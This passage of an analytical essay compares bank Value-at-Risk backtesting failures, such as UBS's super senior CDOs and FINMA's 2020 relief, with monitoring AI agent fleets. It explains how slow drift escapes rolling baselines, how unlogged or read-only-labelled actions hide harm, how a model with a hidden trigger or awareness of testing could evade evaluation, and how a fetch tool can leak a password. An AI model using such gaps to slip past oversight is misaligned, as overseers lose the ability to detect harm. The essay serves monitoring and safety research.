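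Before the crisis, exceptions occurred on between 0% and 0.4% of days at the four banks with long enough records, compared with the 1% expected from a correct forecast. The average VaR was roughly twice the loss that the banks exceeded on 1% of days. During the crisis, the exception rate rose to between 2.7% and 10%.

The early forecasts looked cautious partly because the banks' trading results included fees, commissions and interest, which are usually positive, while VaR covered only changes in the value of positions. This extra income hid some exceptions and continued during the crisis, so the forecasts were probably worse than they appear from the exception rates.

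Over the whole period, the exception rates at four of the five banks were statistically indistinguishable from 1%, because having too few exceptions in the quiet years roughly offset having too many in the crisis. A bank that looked only at the total could have concluded that its model was sound. Tests for clustering showed otherwise, because nearly all the exceptions at every bank fell in the crisis.

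The forecasts rose over months, while the size of daily gains and losses changed within days or weeks. Two banks adjusted especially slowly, and their average VaR during the crisis was less than a third of the loss they exceeded on 1% of days. At the other three, a higher VaR still tended to precede a more volatile day, so VaR was still somewhat useful for judging which days were riskier, even when it was too low.

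O'Brien and Jeremy Berkowitz had found much the same pattern in a 2002 study of six large US banks. VaR was too cautious overall between 1998 and 2000, but exceptions clustered after Russia defaulted on its debt in August 1998.

Banks' disclosures show how abruptly the quiet period ended in 2007. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a correct 99% forecast should produce fewer than one exception on average, and a correct 95% forecast about three. FX Markets' *VAR exceptions rise in third quarter* says that for the third quarter of 2007, UBS reported 16 exceptions at 99%, Bear Stearns ten at 95%, and Credit Suisse seven at 99%, up from two in the whole first half of the year.

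UBS's exceptions were its first since 1998. A correct 99% forecast would have produced about 20 exceptions over that period, so their absence was a sign that the model did not fit. UBS's VaR also barely reflected the risk of some of its mortgage positions, so changed markets were not its only problem.

### How far back to look

An obvious remedy is to use a shorter window, so that old, calm data drop out sooner. Suppose a bank uses historical simulation, its results follow a normal distribution, and volatility suddenly doubles and stays there. The table gives the share of days on which losses would then exceed the 99% VaR, for windows of different lengths.

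| Window | Immediately after the change | After three months | After one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 12.2% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Two years | 12.2% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Five years | 12.2% | 10.0% | 4.8% |

A forecast based on a shorter window recovers faster, but it is no better in the first days of a crisis, when the record still contains only calm data. It also has less data to learn from. One year of trading has only two or three days in its worst 1%, and after one quiet year the record no longer includes the last crisis. When O'Brien and Szerszen built VaR forecasts from the five banks' past results, a one-year window was only modestly more accurate than a two-year window, and the exceptions still clustered.

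They also tried a GARCH model, which updates its estimate of volatility every day:

σ²(t) = b₀ + b₁ σ²(t−1) + b₂ ε²(t−1)

Here σ²(t) is the forecast variance for day t, ε(t−1) is the previous day's surprise, and the three b's are constants estimated from the data. A large loss raises the forecast at once, then the effect fades. During the crisis this model still had too many exceptions, but it had fewer than the banks' models, and its exceptions did not cluster. However, after a single very bad day it often predicted more volatility than followed, and at most of the banks its forecasts tracked the next day's volatility slightly less well than the bank's own VaR did.

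These methods are all designed to make the forecast catch up with the market. A bank wants this, because VaR should double if markets become twice as volatile. But an agent monitor is supposed to detect changes in behaviour, and it can no longer detect a change once its baseline has adapted to the new behaviour.

Suppose an agent exports an average of 100 customer records a day, with a standard deviation of 10, and the average then rises by half a record a day. The monitor compares each day with the previous 28, following AWS's advice to collect a few weeks of data and keep updating the baseline. Those 28 days are 14.5 days old on average, so the baseline trails the current level by 14.5 × 0.5, or about 7 records. That is 0.7 standard deviations, well below a warning threshold of two. After 200 days, the gap is still about 7 records, although the agent now exports 200 a day.

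Random variation would set off an occasional alert. The daily chance of crossing a critical line at three standard deviations rises from about 1 in 740 to about 1 in 170. The firm might therefore get one critical alert in 200 days, and could reasonably treat it as noise. If the firm fixed the baseline at the start, the warning line would stay at 120 records, and the agent's average would reach it on day 40.

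A faster drift is not much easier to catch once it is under way. The drift spreads out the values inside the window, which raises the standard deviation the monitor uses to judge each gap. Once a steady drift has lasted longer than the 28-day window, the average gap cannot exceed about 1.8 standard deviations, however steep the drift is. The monitor is most likely to catch the drift in its first days, while most of the window still predates the change.

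One answer is to keep the old baseline as well as the new one. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues hold their baseline fixed while they measure drift, and recommend that firms that update theirs keep the earlier version for audit. A firm could compare each day with both last month and the original baseline. But the comparison with the original will also flag every legitimate change since the agent went into service, and somebody has to sort those from the rest.

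### The exceptions of 2020 and 2025

Bank regulators have had to decide what to do when a whole industry's baselines fail at the same time. A bank's capital charge depends on a multiplier applied to its average VaR. The multiplier starts at three and rises when the bank has had too many exceptions over the past 250 trading days.

When the COVID-19 pandemic hit markets in early 2020, Credit Suisse went from no exceptions in January to seven by the end of March. finews.asia's *Credit Suisse Wins Breather Over Risk Spike* reported that seven were enough to raise its capital requirement. The requirement did not rise, because on 14 April the Swiss financial regulator, FINMA (2020), froze every bank's count at its 1 February level. The freeze was due to end on 1 July, but in May FINMA made the approach part of its normal supervision. UBS did not need the relief. Its *31 December 2020 Pillar 3 report*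 (2021) shows that the bank's count rose from zero to three during the year and its multiplier stayed at three.

Other countries took similar steps. The British regulator let banks offset the effect of new exceptions, as Vester and Lovegrove explained in *PRA statements on approach to VAR back-testing exceptions* (2020). In the United States, certain banks could keep the multiplier they had at the end of 2019, according to regreport.info's *OCC bulletin provides Q&A on COVID impacts on market volatility* (2020).

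FINMA argued that the multiplier exists to make banks repair faulty models, and that most of the new exceptions came from higher volatility instead. This is a sensible reason to hold capital requirements steady, since an automatic increase would have hit banks in the middle of a crisis. It is less convincing as a defence of the models, because a VaR forecast is supposed to reflect how volatile markets are, and forecasts that relied on calm months were too low. FINMA still required banks to report every exception, explain its causes within a month, and check whether it would remain after a routine update of the model.

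The penalty did take effect in 2025. JPMorgan Chase had two exceptions in the last quarter of 2024 and two in the first quarter of 2025, with losses between 108% and 262% of VaR (Risk.net, *JP Morgan's VAR limits blown twice during haywire Q1*). Two more followed in the second quarter, when new US tariffs unsettled markets. The six exceptions raised the bank's multiplier above the minimum for the first time since 2022, which added $4.1 billion to its risk-weighted assets, the total on which regulators base capital requirements (*Double VAR breach in Q2 adds $4.1bn to JP Morgan's market RWAs*).

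JPMorgan Chase uses twelve months of market data for this VaR. The bank acknowledges in its disclosures that exceptions can occur more or less often than the expected one day in 100 if current volatility is very different from the past year's. The multiplier was 3.5 at the end of June and remained there at the end of September, after two more exceptions. It was back to 3.0 at the end of December, although the bank reported another two exceptions that quarter.

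The losses were small compared with those of 2007. Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m* put the second quarter's two losses at a combined $188 million, while the bank's traders earned an average of $139 million a day. A somewhat outdated baseline can be tolerable when the losses that exceed it are modest.

### When an agent's baseline expires

An agent's baseline can become outdated because its own developers or model supplier changed something, whereas a bank's historical data usually becomes outdated because of market changes the bank did not cause.

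Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) propose a monitor in *Recursive Governance* that converts an agent's written reasoning into lists of numbers and averages them over a set of approved runs to form a baseline. The monitor then measures how far recent reasoning has moved from that baseline. They argue that the baseline loses its meaning when the supplier releases a new version of the underlying model, and that continuing to use it may produce false alarms or false reassurance. They would suspend the agent, discard the baseline, and build another from new test runs, with at least 500 for the riskiest agents. They would also require new tests after a change to the agent's standing instructions. They tested the monitor on synthetic numbers, so the paper does not show how far a real model update moves a baseline.

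Frequent model releases make baselines hard to maintain. AWS recommends taking two to four weeks to collect a baseline. If a supplier released a new model every two weeks and a firm moved its agents to each one, the firm would have to replace its baselines at least as fast as it could build them. Few firms would switch so often, and a firm can avoid most of the problem by staying on one version for several months. But it would then miss any improvements in the newer models, including safety improvements.

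New tools can disturb a baseline as much as new models do. In the earlier example, an agent's writes rose from 5% to 25% of its tool calls, and the divergence from its baseline was about 0.065. Suppose its developers instead give it a harmless calculator, which takes up 20% of its calls while reads, searches and writes stay in the same proportions to one another. The divergence is then about 0.108, so by this measure adding the calculator is a bigger departure from normal than the increase in writes. A new task has a similar effect, which is why MI9 keeps a separate baseline for each goal.

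After an update, every agent that uses the new model may depart from its baseline on the same day. If the firm silences the alerts and starts a new baseline, it will record as normal any bad habit the new model brings, such as skipping a confirmation step before deleting files. Resetting the baseline is still the natural response, because the firm knows why the figures moved and most of the alerts are probably harmless. FINMA set aside exceptions in 2020 for much the same reason.

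For this reason Narayanan and Nagaraj want people to approve a baseline before a monitor relies on it. Reviewers would read at least a tenth of the recorded reasoning and mark it as acceptable, and the test tasks would have to include unusual cases and deliberate attacks. In their simulation, one common way of setting the alarm threshold caused the monitor to flag about 90% of the riskiest class of agents even though their behaviour had not changed. That method split the 500 approved runs into halves and measured how much the halves differed. The live monitor averaged only 100 recent runs, and an average over 100 runs varies more than one over 250. When they set the threshold using samples of the same sizes as in live monitoring, the false alarms disappeared.

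A firm that runs agents can test a new model on last month's tasks before putting it into service, and can add conditions that last month did not contain, such as a corrupted tool or a malicious web page. This gives it an advantage over a bank, which can test its portfolio only against past or imagined markets. Banks later did this with stressed VaR, which uses data from a period of crisis. Testing an agent is still an imperfect substitute for observing it in live work, because the firm has to think of the conditions to include.

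## How much data it takes to test a monitor of rare events

A correct 99% VaR forecast produces two or three exceptions a year, so a bank has very few events with which to test its model, even if the past resembles the present. A firm testing a monitor for catastrophic agent actions may have no events to use.

### The Basel traffic lights

Every quarter, a bank counts its exceptions over the most recent 250 or so trading days. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) sorts the results into three zones. Zero to four exceptions is green, and the supervisor normally does nothing. Five to nine is yellow, and the bank's capital multiplier generally rises with the count, starting at about 3.4 for five exceptions, up from 3 in the green zone. Ten or more is red, which almost certainly means the model is faulty.

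If days are independent and each has the same probability p of an exception, the number of exceptions X follows the binomial distribution:

P(X = x) = C(250, x) pˣ (1 − p)²⁵⁰⁻ˣ

Here C(250, x) is the number of ways to choose x days out of 250. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* tabulates these probabilities. It keeps the same zone boundaries but calls the middle zone amber. The probabilities give the following chances of landing in each zone.

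| True exception rate | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | Under 0.1% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A correct model falls outside the green zone about 11% of the time, while a model with a 2% exception rate, twice what it should be, stays inside it about 44% of the time. If results are normally distributed, the model with the 2% rate understates VaR by about 12%, and a model with a 3% rate understates it by about 19%. The shortfall can be larger when extreme losses are more common than in a normal distribution.

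Moving the boundary reduces one error but increases the other. If yellow began at seven exceptions, a correct model would leave the green zone 1.4% of the time, but the 2% model would stay in it 76% of the time. More data would reduce both errors. If models failed at 15 or more exceptions in 1,000 days, a correct model would fail about 8% of the time and the 2% model would pass about 10% of the time. But 1,000 days is four years of trading, which can easily include both calm and crisis. O'Brien and Szerszen found that too few exceptions in calm periods can offset too many in a crisis.

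The Basel Committee acknowledged in 1996 that no cut-off could reject all the bad models without also rejecting many good ones. It adopted the test anyway because it preferred a limited rule to pure judgement or to a standard that gave banks no incentive to improve their models.

### Testing the count and the clustering

Paul Kupiec published a more formal test of the count in 1995. It compares the probability of seeing x exceptions in n days at the promised rate p with their probability at the rate that actually occurred, x/n:

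LR(count) = −2 ln [ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ pˣ / ((1 − x/n)ⁿ⁻ˣ (x/n)ˣ) ]

The statistic is zero when the two rates match and grows as the gap between them widens. In a long record, a correct model's statistic exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time, so analysts usually reject a model above that value. For a 99% VaR over 250 days, they would reject a model with no exceptions or with seven or more. Unlike the traffic lights, the test can therefore detect a forecast that is too cautious, such as UBS's in its years without an exception. It is no better than the traffic lights at detecting the model with a 2% exception rate, which passes about 76% of the time.

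Peter Christoffersen's test, from 1998, looks for clustering. If a model keeps up with the market, an exception today should not make another one tomorrow more likely. Let π₁₁ be the exception rate on days that follow an exception, π₀₁ the rate on days that follow an ordinary day, and π the rate over all days. Let n₀₁ be the number of times an exception followed an ordinary day, and define n₀₀, n₁₀ and n₁₁ in the same way. Then

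LR(clustering) = −2 ln [ (1 − π)^(n₀₀+n₁₀) π^(n₀₁+n₁₁) / ((1 − π₀₁)^n₀₀ π₀₁^n₀₁ (1 − π₁₁)^n₁₀ π₁₁^n₁₁) ]

A bank with four exceptions in 250 days is in the green zone however those exceptions are spaced. The clustering statistic is about 0.1 if they are scattered through the year and about 23.5 if they fall on four consecutive days, which is far above the same 3.84 threshold. Adding the count and clustering statistics gives a joint test of both.

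The difference matters because a bank may survive one bad day but not a run of them. In *Study Shows Bank Risk-Assessment Tool Not Responding Adequately to Market Fluctuations* (2009), a North Carolina State University press release, the economist Denis Pelletier gives the example of a bank with a VaR of $100 million and reserves of $300 million. The bank could absorb a $150 million loss, but several such losses in a row could force it to sell illiquid assets.

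In *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, an early version of their study of six US banks, Berkowitz and O'Brien (2001) used both tests. The clustering test was significant at only two banks, although almost all the exceptions fell within the same three months. The test compares each day only with the day before, so it misses exceptions that come every few days. Berkowitz and O'Brien had too few observations to look for longer patterns.

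### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a firm reviews n agent actions and finds none of them harmful. If each action has an independent probability p of being harmful, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 in this bound comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the bound, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand formalised in 1983, to work out what safety tests of AI models can establish. Ruling out a harm rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes only 299 clean trials. A million clean actions rule out rates above three per million, but in a fleet that takes ten million actions a day, that rate would still mean 30 harmful actions a day.

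To show that harmful actions happen less than once a day, this firm would need 30 million clean actions, or three days of the fleet's work. Showing that they happen less than once a year would take three clean years. A bigger fleet would not shorten the wait, because it would have more chances to fail as well as more data.

These figures assume that somebody has judged every action correctly. A bank usually learns of its trading losses the same day, when it values its positions, but a firm may not learn for months that an agent leaked data.

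These calculations also assume that failures are independent. If the danger is a shared fault that strikes the whole fleet at once, the sample size is the number of days observed, however many actions the agents took. A hundred days without such a fault give an upper bound of about 3% on its daily probability. That does not rule out a shock as likely as the one in Nagaraj and Lee's illustration, which accounted for most of the tail risk.

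Kaur also argues that critics undervalue clean results when the harm is common. She considers a test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. She then compares two possible harm rates, one half the other. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is only 1.3. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result shifts the odds by less than a factor of two if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

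Making a test better at distinguishing unsafe models from safe ones helps more than making it longer. In Kaur's hypothetical example, a procedure draws out harmful behaviour from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed attempt is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts from a passive test at the 0.1% rate. A procedure that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models provides no evidence, however high its success rate.

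### The alert burden

Rarity also makes alerts harder to use. Suppose one action in a million is harmful, and a detector catches 99% of harmful actions while wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless ones. On a day with ten million actions, ten are harmful and the detector catches about ten of them. It also flags about 10,000 harmless actions. In general, if r is the rate of harmful actions, d the share of them that the detector catches and f the share of harmless actions it flags, then

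share of alerts that are true = d r / (d r + f (1 − r))

which is about 0.1% here. At two minutes per alert, reviewing them all would take about 42 people working eight hours each. For half the alerts to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million, a thousandth of what it is.

A second detector can check the first one's alarms. If it is as accurate as the first and makes independent mistakes, it will cut the false alarms from 10,000 to about ten and still pass on nearly all the true ones. But if it repeats half of the first detector's false alarms, about 5,000 will remain. Two language models may well share mistakes, given the correlated errors Kim and colleagues measured.

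It is also hard to show that a detector catches 99% of harmful actions. If a firm knows of ten past incidents and the detector catches all ten, the 95% upper bound on the share it misses is still 26%. To show at the same confidence level that it misses less than 1%, the firm would need 299 incidents without a miss. Past incidents are a biased sample too, because they exclude any that neither the detector nor anyone else noticed. Planted test incidents can make up the shortfall if they resemble real ones.

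### Extrapolating from the worst observations

Another approach is to estimate the rate of events too rare to observe from the shape of the tail that can be observed. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that justifies this. Under fairly general conditions, losses above a high threshold u approximately follow one family of curves:

P(L > u + y, given L > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

The parameter β sets the scale, and ξ sets how slowly the tail decays. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/β), so each further million of loss reduces the probability by the same factor. A positive ξ makes very large losses much more likely.

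The invented trading desk lost more than $6.3 million on five of its 500 days, and those five losses exceeded that amount by an average of $2.98 million. If the desk wants to estimate the loss it should exceed on one day in 10,000, or about once in 40 years, the estimate is $20 million with ξ at zero and $33 million with ξ at 0.5 and the same average excess. Five observations are far too few to choose between those values of ξ, so the estimate depends heavily on which value the desk assumes.

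*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, applies this idea to language models. A model samples its words partly at random, so it can refuse the same request hundreds of times and then comply. The paper defines a request's elicitation probability, p, as the chance that the request produces the harmful output. These probabilities contain more information than a count of failures, because they can show which requests came closest to producing a harmful output even when none did.

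They convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. They then assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls in a straight line:

ln P(score > ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set, then extend the line to the score that only one request in n should exceed, where n is the number of requests expected after release. Using a straight line assumes that ξ is zero on this scale. They expect this by analogy with how regularly models improve during training, and they offer the analogy as intuition, not proof.

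The main experiment used up to 100,000 machine-written requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. Jones and colleagues used tests on 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the misses were large enough that the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method, which is a valuable improvement for safety.

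Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but misses other harmful answers. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, and checked them for a key term. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. They also tested 100,000 sets of standing instructions on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The average error in the forecast probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. These questions are closer to what agents do, although a model's answers may not match its behaviour at work.

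### Making rare outputs more common

The forecasts need an elicitation probability for every test request, and measuring a small one by repetition is expensive. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost with importance sampling. They alter the model so that it misbehaves more often, sample answers from the altered version, and give each answer a weight to correct for the alteration:

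estimated probability = average of h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the probability that the original model gives that answer, and q(x) is the probability that the altered model does. An answer the alteration made a hundred times more likely counts for a hundredth as much.

On five small open models, this method matched the estimates from plain repetition while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It can measure a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. The method assumes that the altered model misbehaves in the same ways as the original. If the original has a rare kind of harmful answer that the altered version almost never gives, a limited sample will probably miss it.

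Angell and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests. When they took only its most likely answer to each, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 answers per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Rewording a request without changing its meaning could also shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, rewording raised the estimated probability from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand.

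Angell and colleagues therefore recommend estimating risk over many requests, and they use extreme value theory to predict the worst case among untested requests. Their predictions from 30% of a set of reworded requests matched the results on the other 70% well. Since they split the set at random, versions of the same request were probably in both parts, which would have made the prediction easier.

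### Estimates from inside the model

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, has studied much smaller probabilities in much simpler models. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a model given random text would choose one particular next token. They used models with one, two and four layers, and tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured those probabilities by running each model about 4.3 billion times on each of eight kinds of text. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs, too few for plain sampling to produce most of the events even once.

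Wu and Hilton compared two approaches. In importance sampling, they searched for inputs that made the token likely and then corrected for the search. The other approach used the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Their best activation-based method split each recorded set of activations into two parts, treated the parts as independent, and recombined them in every possible way, turning 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling gave the best estimates.

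Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison on the same models and added a method that breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones:

P(event) = P(level 1) × P(level 2, given level 1) × … × P(event, given the last level)

Nine steps, each with a probability of one in ten, have a combined probability of one in a billion, and each step is common enough to measure. The chain runs on simulated activations, which the researchers draw from a bell-like curve with heavy tails. On the rarest tokens, the methods that search for inputs often found none and estimated a probability of zero. The recombination method overestimated the probabilities, most of all for the rarest events. The new method came closer on average, but its estimates were sometimes far too low where real activations did not fit the assumed curve. Parulekar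 and Liu conclude that an auditor who mainly fears underestimating the probability of a catastrophe may prefer the method that overestimates.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), a more recent paper from the Alignment Research Center, reports a method that calculates a network's average output from its structure, with substantially less computation than sampling requires. So far the method applies only to wide, untrained networks. All this work deals with simpler cases than agents, whose harmful actions involve many tokens and many steps. Angell and colleagues studied full answers, but only answers to single messages, from models that do not reason at length before answering.

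### When the worst events have a different cause

Extrapolation assumes that the worst events are more extreme versions of the bad ones already recorded. Suppose a model has an ordinary tendency to give in to persuasive requests, and a separate fault that one request in 100,000 triggers. A test of 1,000 requests has a 1% chance of including a trigger. If it doesn't include one, its ten highest scores all come from the ordinary tendency, and the fitted line contains no information about the fault. At the same rate, a fleet taking ten million actions a day would trigger the fault about 100 times a day.

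Some such faults would not show up in any amount of ordinary testing. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

Jones and colleagues accept much of this objection. They assume that requests after release come from the same distribution as the test requests, and they checked their forecasts on sets at most about a thousand times larger than the tests. They hope that past requests will represent future ones for many risks. They also propose running the forecasts continuously on live requests, so that the data keep up with changes in use. This would help only if a new problem caused milder cases before a catastrophe.

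They also point out that the main alternative, deliberately searching for failures, relies on its own assumptions. A search can miss a failure by looking in the wrong place, and it can find failures too rare to matter.

Wu and Hilton see changing conditions as a main reason for this research. They suggest defining a distribution of inputs that gives some probability, however small, to anything the model might meet in use, then estimating the chance of a catastrophe over that distribution. This would not require finding the input that triggers the catastrophe. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* also aims to estimate rare behaviour without testing the model on particular inputs.

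Wu and Hilton show that it is possible in principle to estimate the probability of a rare output without finding an input that produces it. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, which is a scrambled code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen code, but the probability of that code is easy to calculate by treating the output as random. This works because the code has no exploitable pattern. A hidden trigger is a pattern, so an estimate that treats parts of the model as independent could miss it.

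Kaur argues that for harms too rare for any feasible test to rule out, the field should rely on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks. She adds that if a model detects when it is being tested and follows a single strategy throughout, thousands of trials may reveal little more than that strategy.

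## Risks that the measure recorded as zero

A risk that is neither rare nor hard to estimate can also go unnoticed if the calculation leaves it out. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008) describes how this happened with UBS's largest source of loss in the financial crisis. The Commission, which supervised Swiss banks, relied partly on UBS's own inquiry and conceded that supervisors had also failed to recognise the risks in time.

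### The safest slice of a CDO

A collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, is a pool of debts that a bank has divided into slices. The lowest slice takes the first losses, and the top slice, called super senior, loses money only after losses have wiped out every slice below it. Rating agencies gave the super senior slice their best grade, AAA, and it paid so little interest that it was hard to sell. UBS's CDO desk therefore kept the super senior slices of the CDOs it created. It also bought $20.8 billion of super senior slices from third parties.

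The AAA grade did not show how suddenly a super senior slice could lose value. UBS's desk specialised in CDOs whose pools consisted of middle slices of earlier mortgage pools. Suppose each middle slice absorbs its mortgage pool's losses between 5% and 8%, and the super senior slice is the top 60% of the CDO. If every mortgage pool loses 6.2%, the CDO's pool loses 40% of its value, which wipes out the lower slices but leaves the super senior slice intact. At 7%, the super senior slice has lost about 44%, and at 8% it is worthless.

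Corporate and government bonds with the same grade do not behave like this. While analysing losses at the bank's in-house hedge fund, UBS's internal auditors mentioned the difference to a risk committee. The committee asked whether the investment bank had similar risks, but the answer arrived after the crisis had begun.

### How the positions dropped out of the reports

UBS's risk measures relied so heavily on AAA ratings that adding super senior positions left VaR unchanged. Under the normal method, a 99% VaR limit of V allows a single holding of up to V/(2.33σ), where σ is the asset's daily volatility. A limit of $10 million allows $429 million of an asset whose daily volatility is 1%, and about $43 billion of one whose volatility is 0.01%. If the model sets the volatility to zero, the limit allows any amount. Because the super senior positions added nothing to VaR, they did not appear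 in key internal risk reports, and most business lines had no separate limit on the nominal size of positions.

Netting also hid positions. Reports to senior management showed what remained after subtracting hedges, so a position that the bank considered fully hedged did not appear. For one large group of super senior slices, the hedge covered only the first 2% to 4% of losses. According to UBS's explanation to shareholders, quoted in Salmon's *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds*, the desk had studied past price movements, concluded that losses would not exceed the protection, and treated the positions as fully hedged.

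On an invented $1 billion holding with a 3% hedge, a fall in value of d costs the bank

loss = $1 billion × max(0, d − 3%)

If a bank holds a $1 billion position and hedges only the first 3% of losses, a 2% fall in the position's value costs it nothing, a 10% fall costs $70 million and a 40% fall costs $370 million. The bank's net report shows zero in all three cases. At UBS, trades hedged this way had produced about 63% of the super senior losses by the end of 2007.

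UBS had insured other positions with specialist bond insurers. Such a position counts as riskless in a net report, but the insurer becomes more likely to default as the CDOs it has insured lose value. UBS did not take this into account.

The bank's super senior holdings reached $50 billion before the crisis. In 2007 and the first half of 2008, it wrote down about $21.7 billion on them, which was 43% of the holdings and about half of its total write-downs of $42.8 billion.

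Stress tests did not provide an independent check because they used the same optimistic assumptions as VaR. UBS's own research analysts published evidence that the subprime mortgage market was deteriorating, but the bank did not act on it. The analysts even gave investors a telephone presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?" *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, a trade press article, reports that the teams trading CDOs and mortgage securities were asking for higher risk limits at the time. However, the analysts had not expected AAA securities to be affected and gave no warning about them, so a manager who read their work could have sold riskier mortgage positions and kept the super senior ones.

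### Growth where the measure reads zero

The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that managers had deliberately damaged the bank or knowingly taken incalculable risks for a bonus. It also did not find that risk controllers had seen the danger and ignored it. The people who built up the positions believed that UBS had enough protection, and they kept adding to the positions in the second quarter of 2007.

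UBS's ordinary rules steered growth towards super senior slices, whether or not anyone intended it. The bank had set its investment bank ambitious profit targets but had little appetite for risk, and it repeatedly refused requests for higher limits. Super senior slices used up almost none of the existing limits, so a desk could buy many of them without requesting an increase. They also required little capital, and UBS lent to its trading desks on favourable terms. The profit on each dollar was small, so the strategy made sense only on a large scale. At a margin of a tenth of a percentage point, for instance, a desk needs $50 billion of assets to earn $50 million a year.

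Kashyap, Rajan and Stein (2008), in *Rethinking Capital Regulation*, put more weight on traders' pay. UBS's traders could count any return above a low internal charge as income, which presumably raised their bonuses. The three economists argue that traders in general have an incentive to take risks their bank's system does not detect, because the return for bearing those risks then looks like the result of skill. This is compatible with the Commission's finding, since a trader can pursue a bonus by buying whatever looks most profitable and sincerely believe it is safe.

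More AAA bond prices or a more precise volatility calculation would not have improved UBS's figure for super senior slices, because their AAA grade had put them in the wrong group. This problem differs from the outdated estimates at the US banks that O'Brien and Szerszen studied, where VaR rose as data from the crisis came in. UBS needed different information, such as the years in which lenders had made the underlying mortgages, and its risk systems held too little of it. Backtesting could not reveal the omission in time either, because UBS's run of exceptions began only after the bank had built up the positions.

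### Zeros in an agent monitor

An agent's log can leave out much of what the agent does. When an agent runs a script, the log may contain a single entry, "run command", no matter how many files the script deletes. If the agent passes work to another company's agent, the log may show the request and nothing after it.

Suppose a fleet takes ten million actions a day, the log covers 98% of them, and reviewers find nothing harmful in the log. If one in 1,000 of the unlogged actions is harmful, the fleet causes 200 harmful actions a day and still has a clean record. A longer clean record would not rule out this harm, because the upper bound of 3/n on the rate of harm applies only to actions that reviewers can sample. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues make complete coverage a condition of their design for governing fleets. They say a firm should narrow or reject the design if important actions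 bypass its checkpoints, and they propose measuring the share of actions that pass through those checkpoints.

Opposite changes can also cancel in a total. Suppose two teams of agents each send an average of 200 e-mails a day to outsiders, with a standard deviation of about 14. If one team rises to 320 while the other drops to 80, the total is still 400, although the busier team is more than eight standard deviations above its average. Separate counts for each team would reveal the change.

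Counting each action separately does not reveal a change in how often actions occur together. Suppose agents read confidential files in 10% of sessions and send something outside the firm in 10%. If the two actions are independent, both occur in 1% of sessions. If they begin to occur only together, that share rises to 10%, but the rate of each action is unchanged.

A dashboard that leaves out deletions whenever a backup exists has the same weakness as UBS's net reports. If the backup covers only part of the database, the firm is treating a partial hedge as a full one.

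Labels can set a recorded risk to zero, as the AAA grade did. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting agents to tools, describe labels that a developer can attach to a tool to mark it as read-only or to indicate whether its changes are destructive. They call every label a hint and require software to distrust labels unless they come from a trusted server. An unlabelled tool counts as one that may make destructive changes, which is a sensibly cautious default.

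A monitor that skips tools labeled read-only relies on whoever wrote the labels. Even an accurate label may not show whether a tool is safe to skip. A tool that fetches web pages changes nothing, but an agent can use it to leak a password by putting the password in the address of the page it requests.

### Harmful sequences of acceptable steps

Some harm comes from a series of steps that would each pass review. Checks on single steps miss risk that builds up across them, and checks on a whole run usually come too late to prevent the harm. *PASTABench* (2026), a set of 1,139 records of agents at work, addresses this timing problem.

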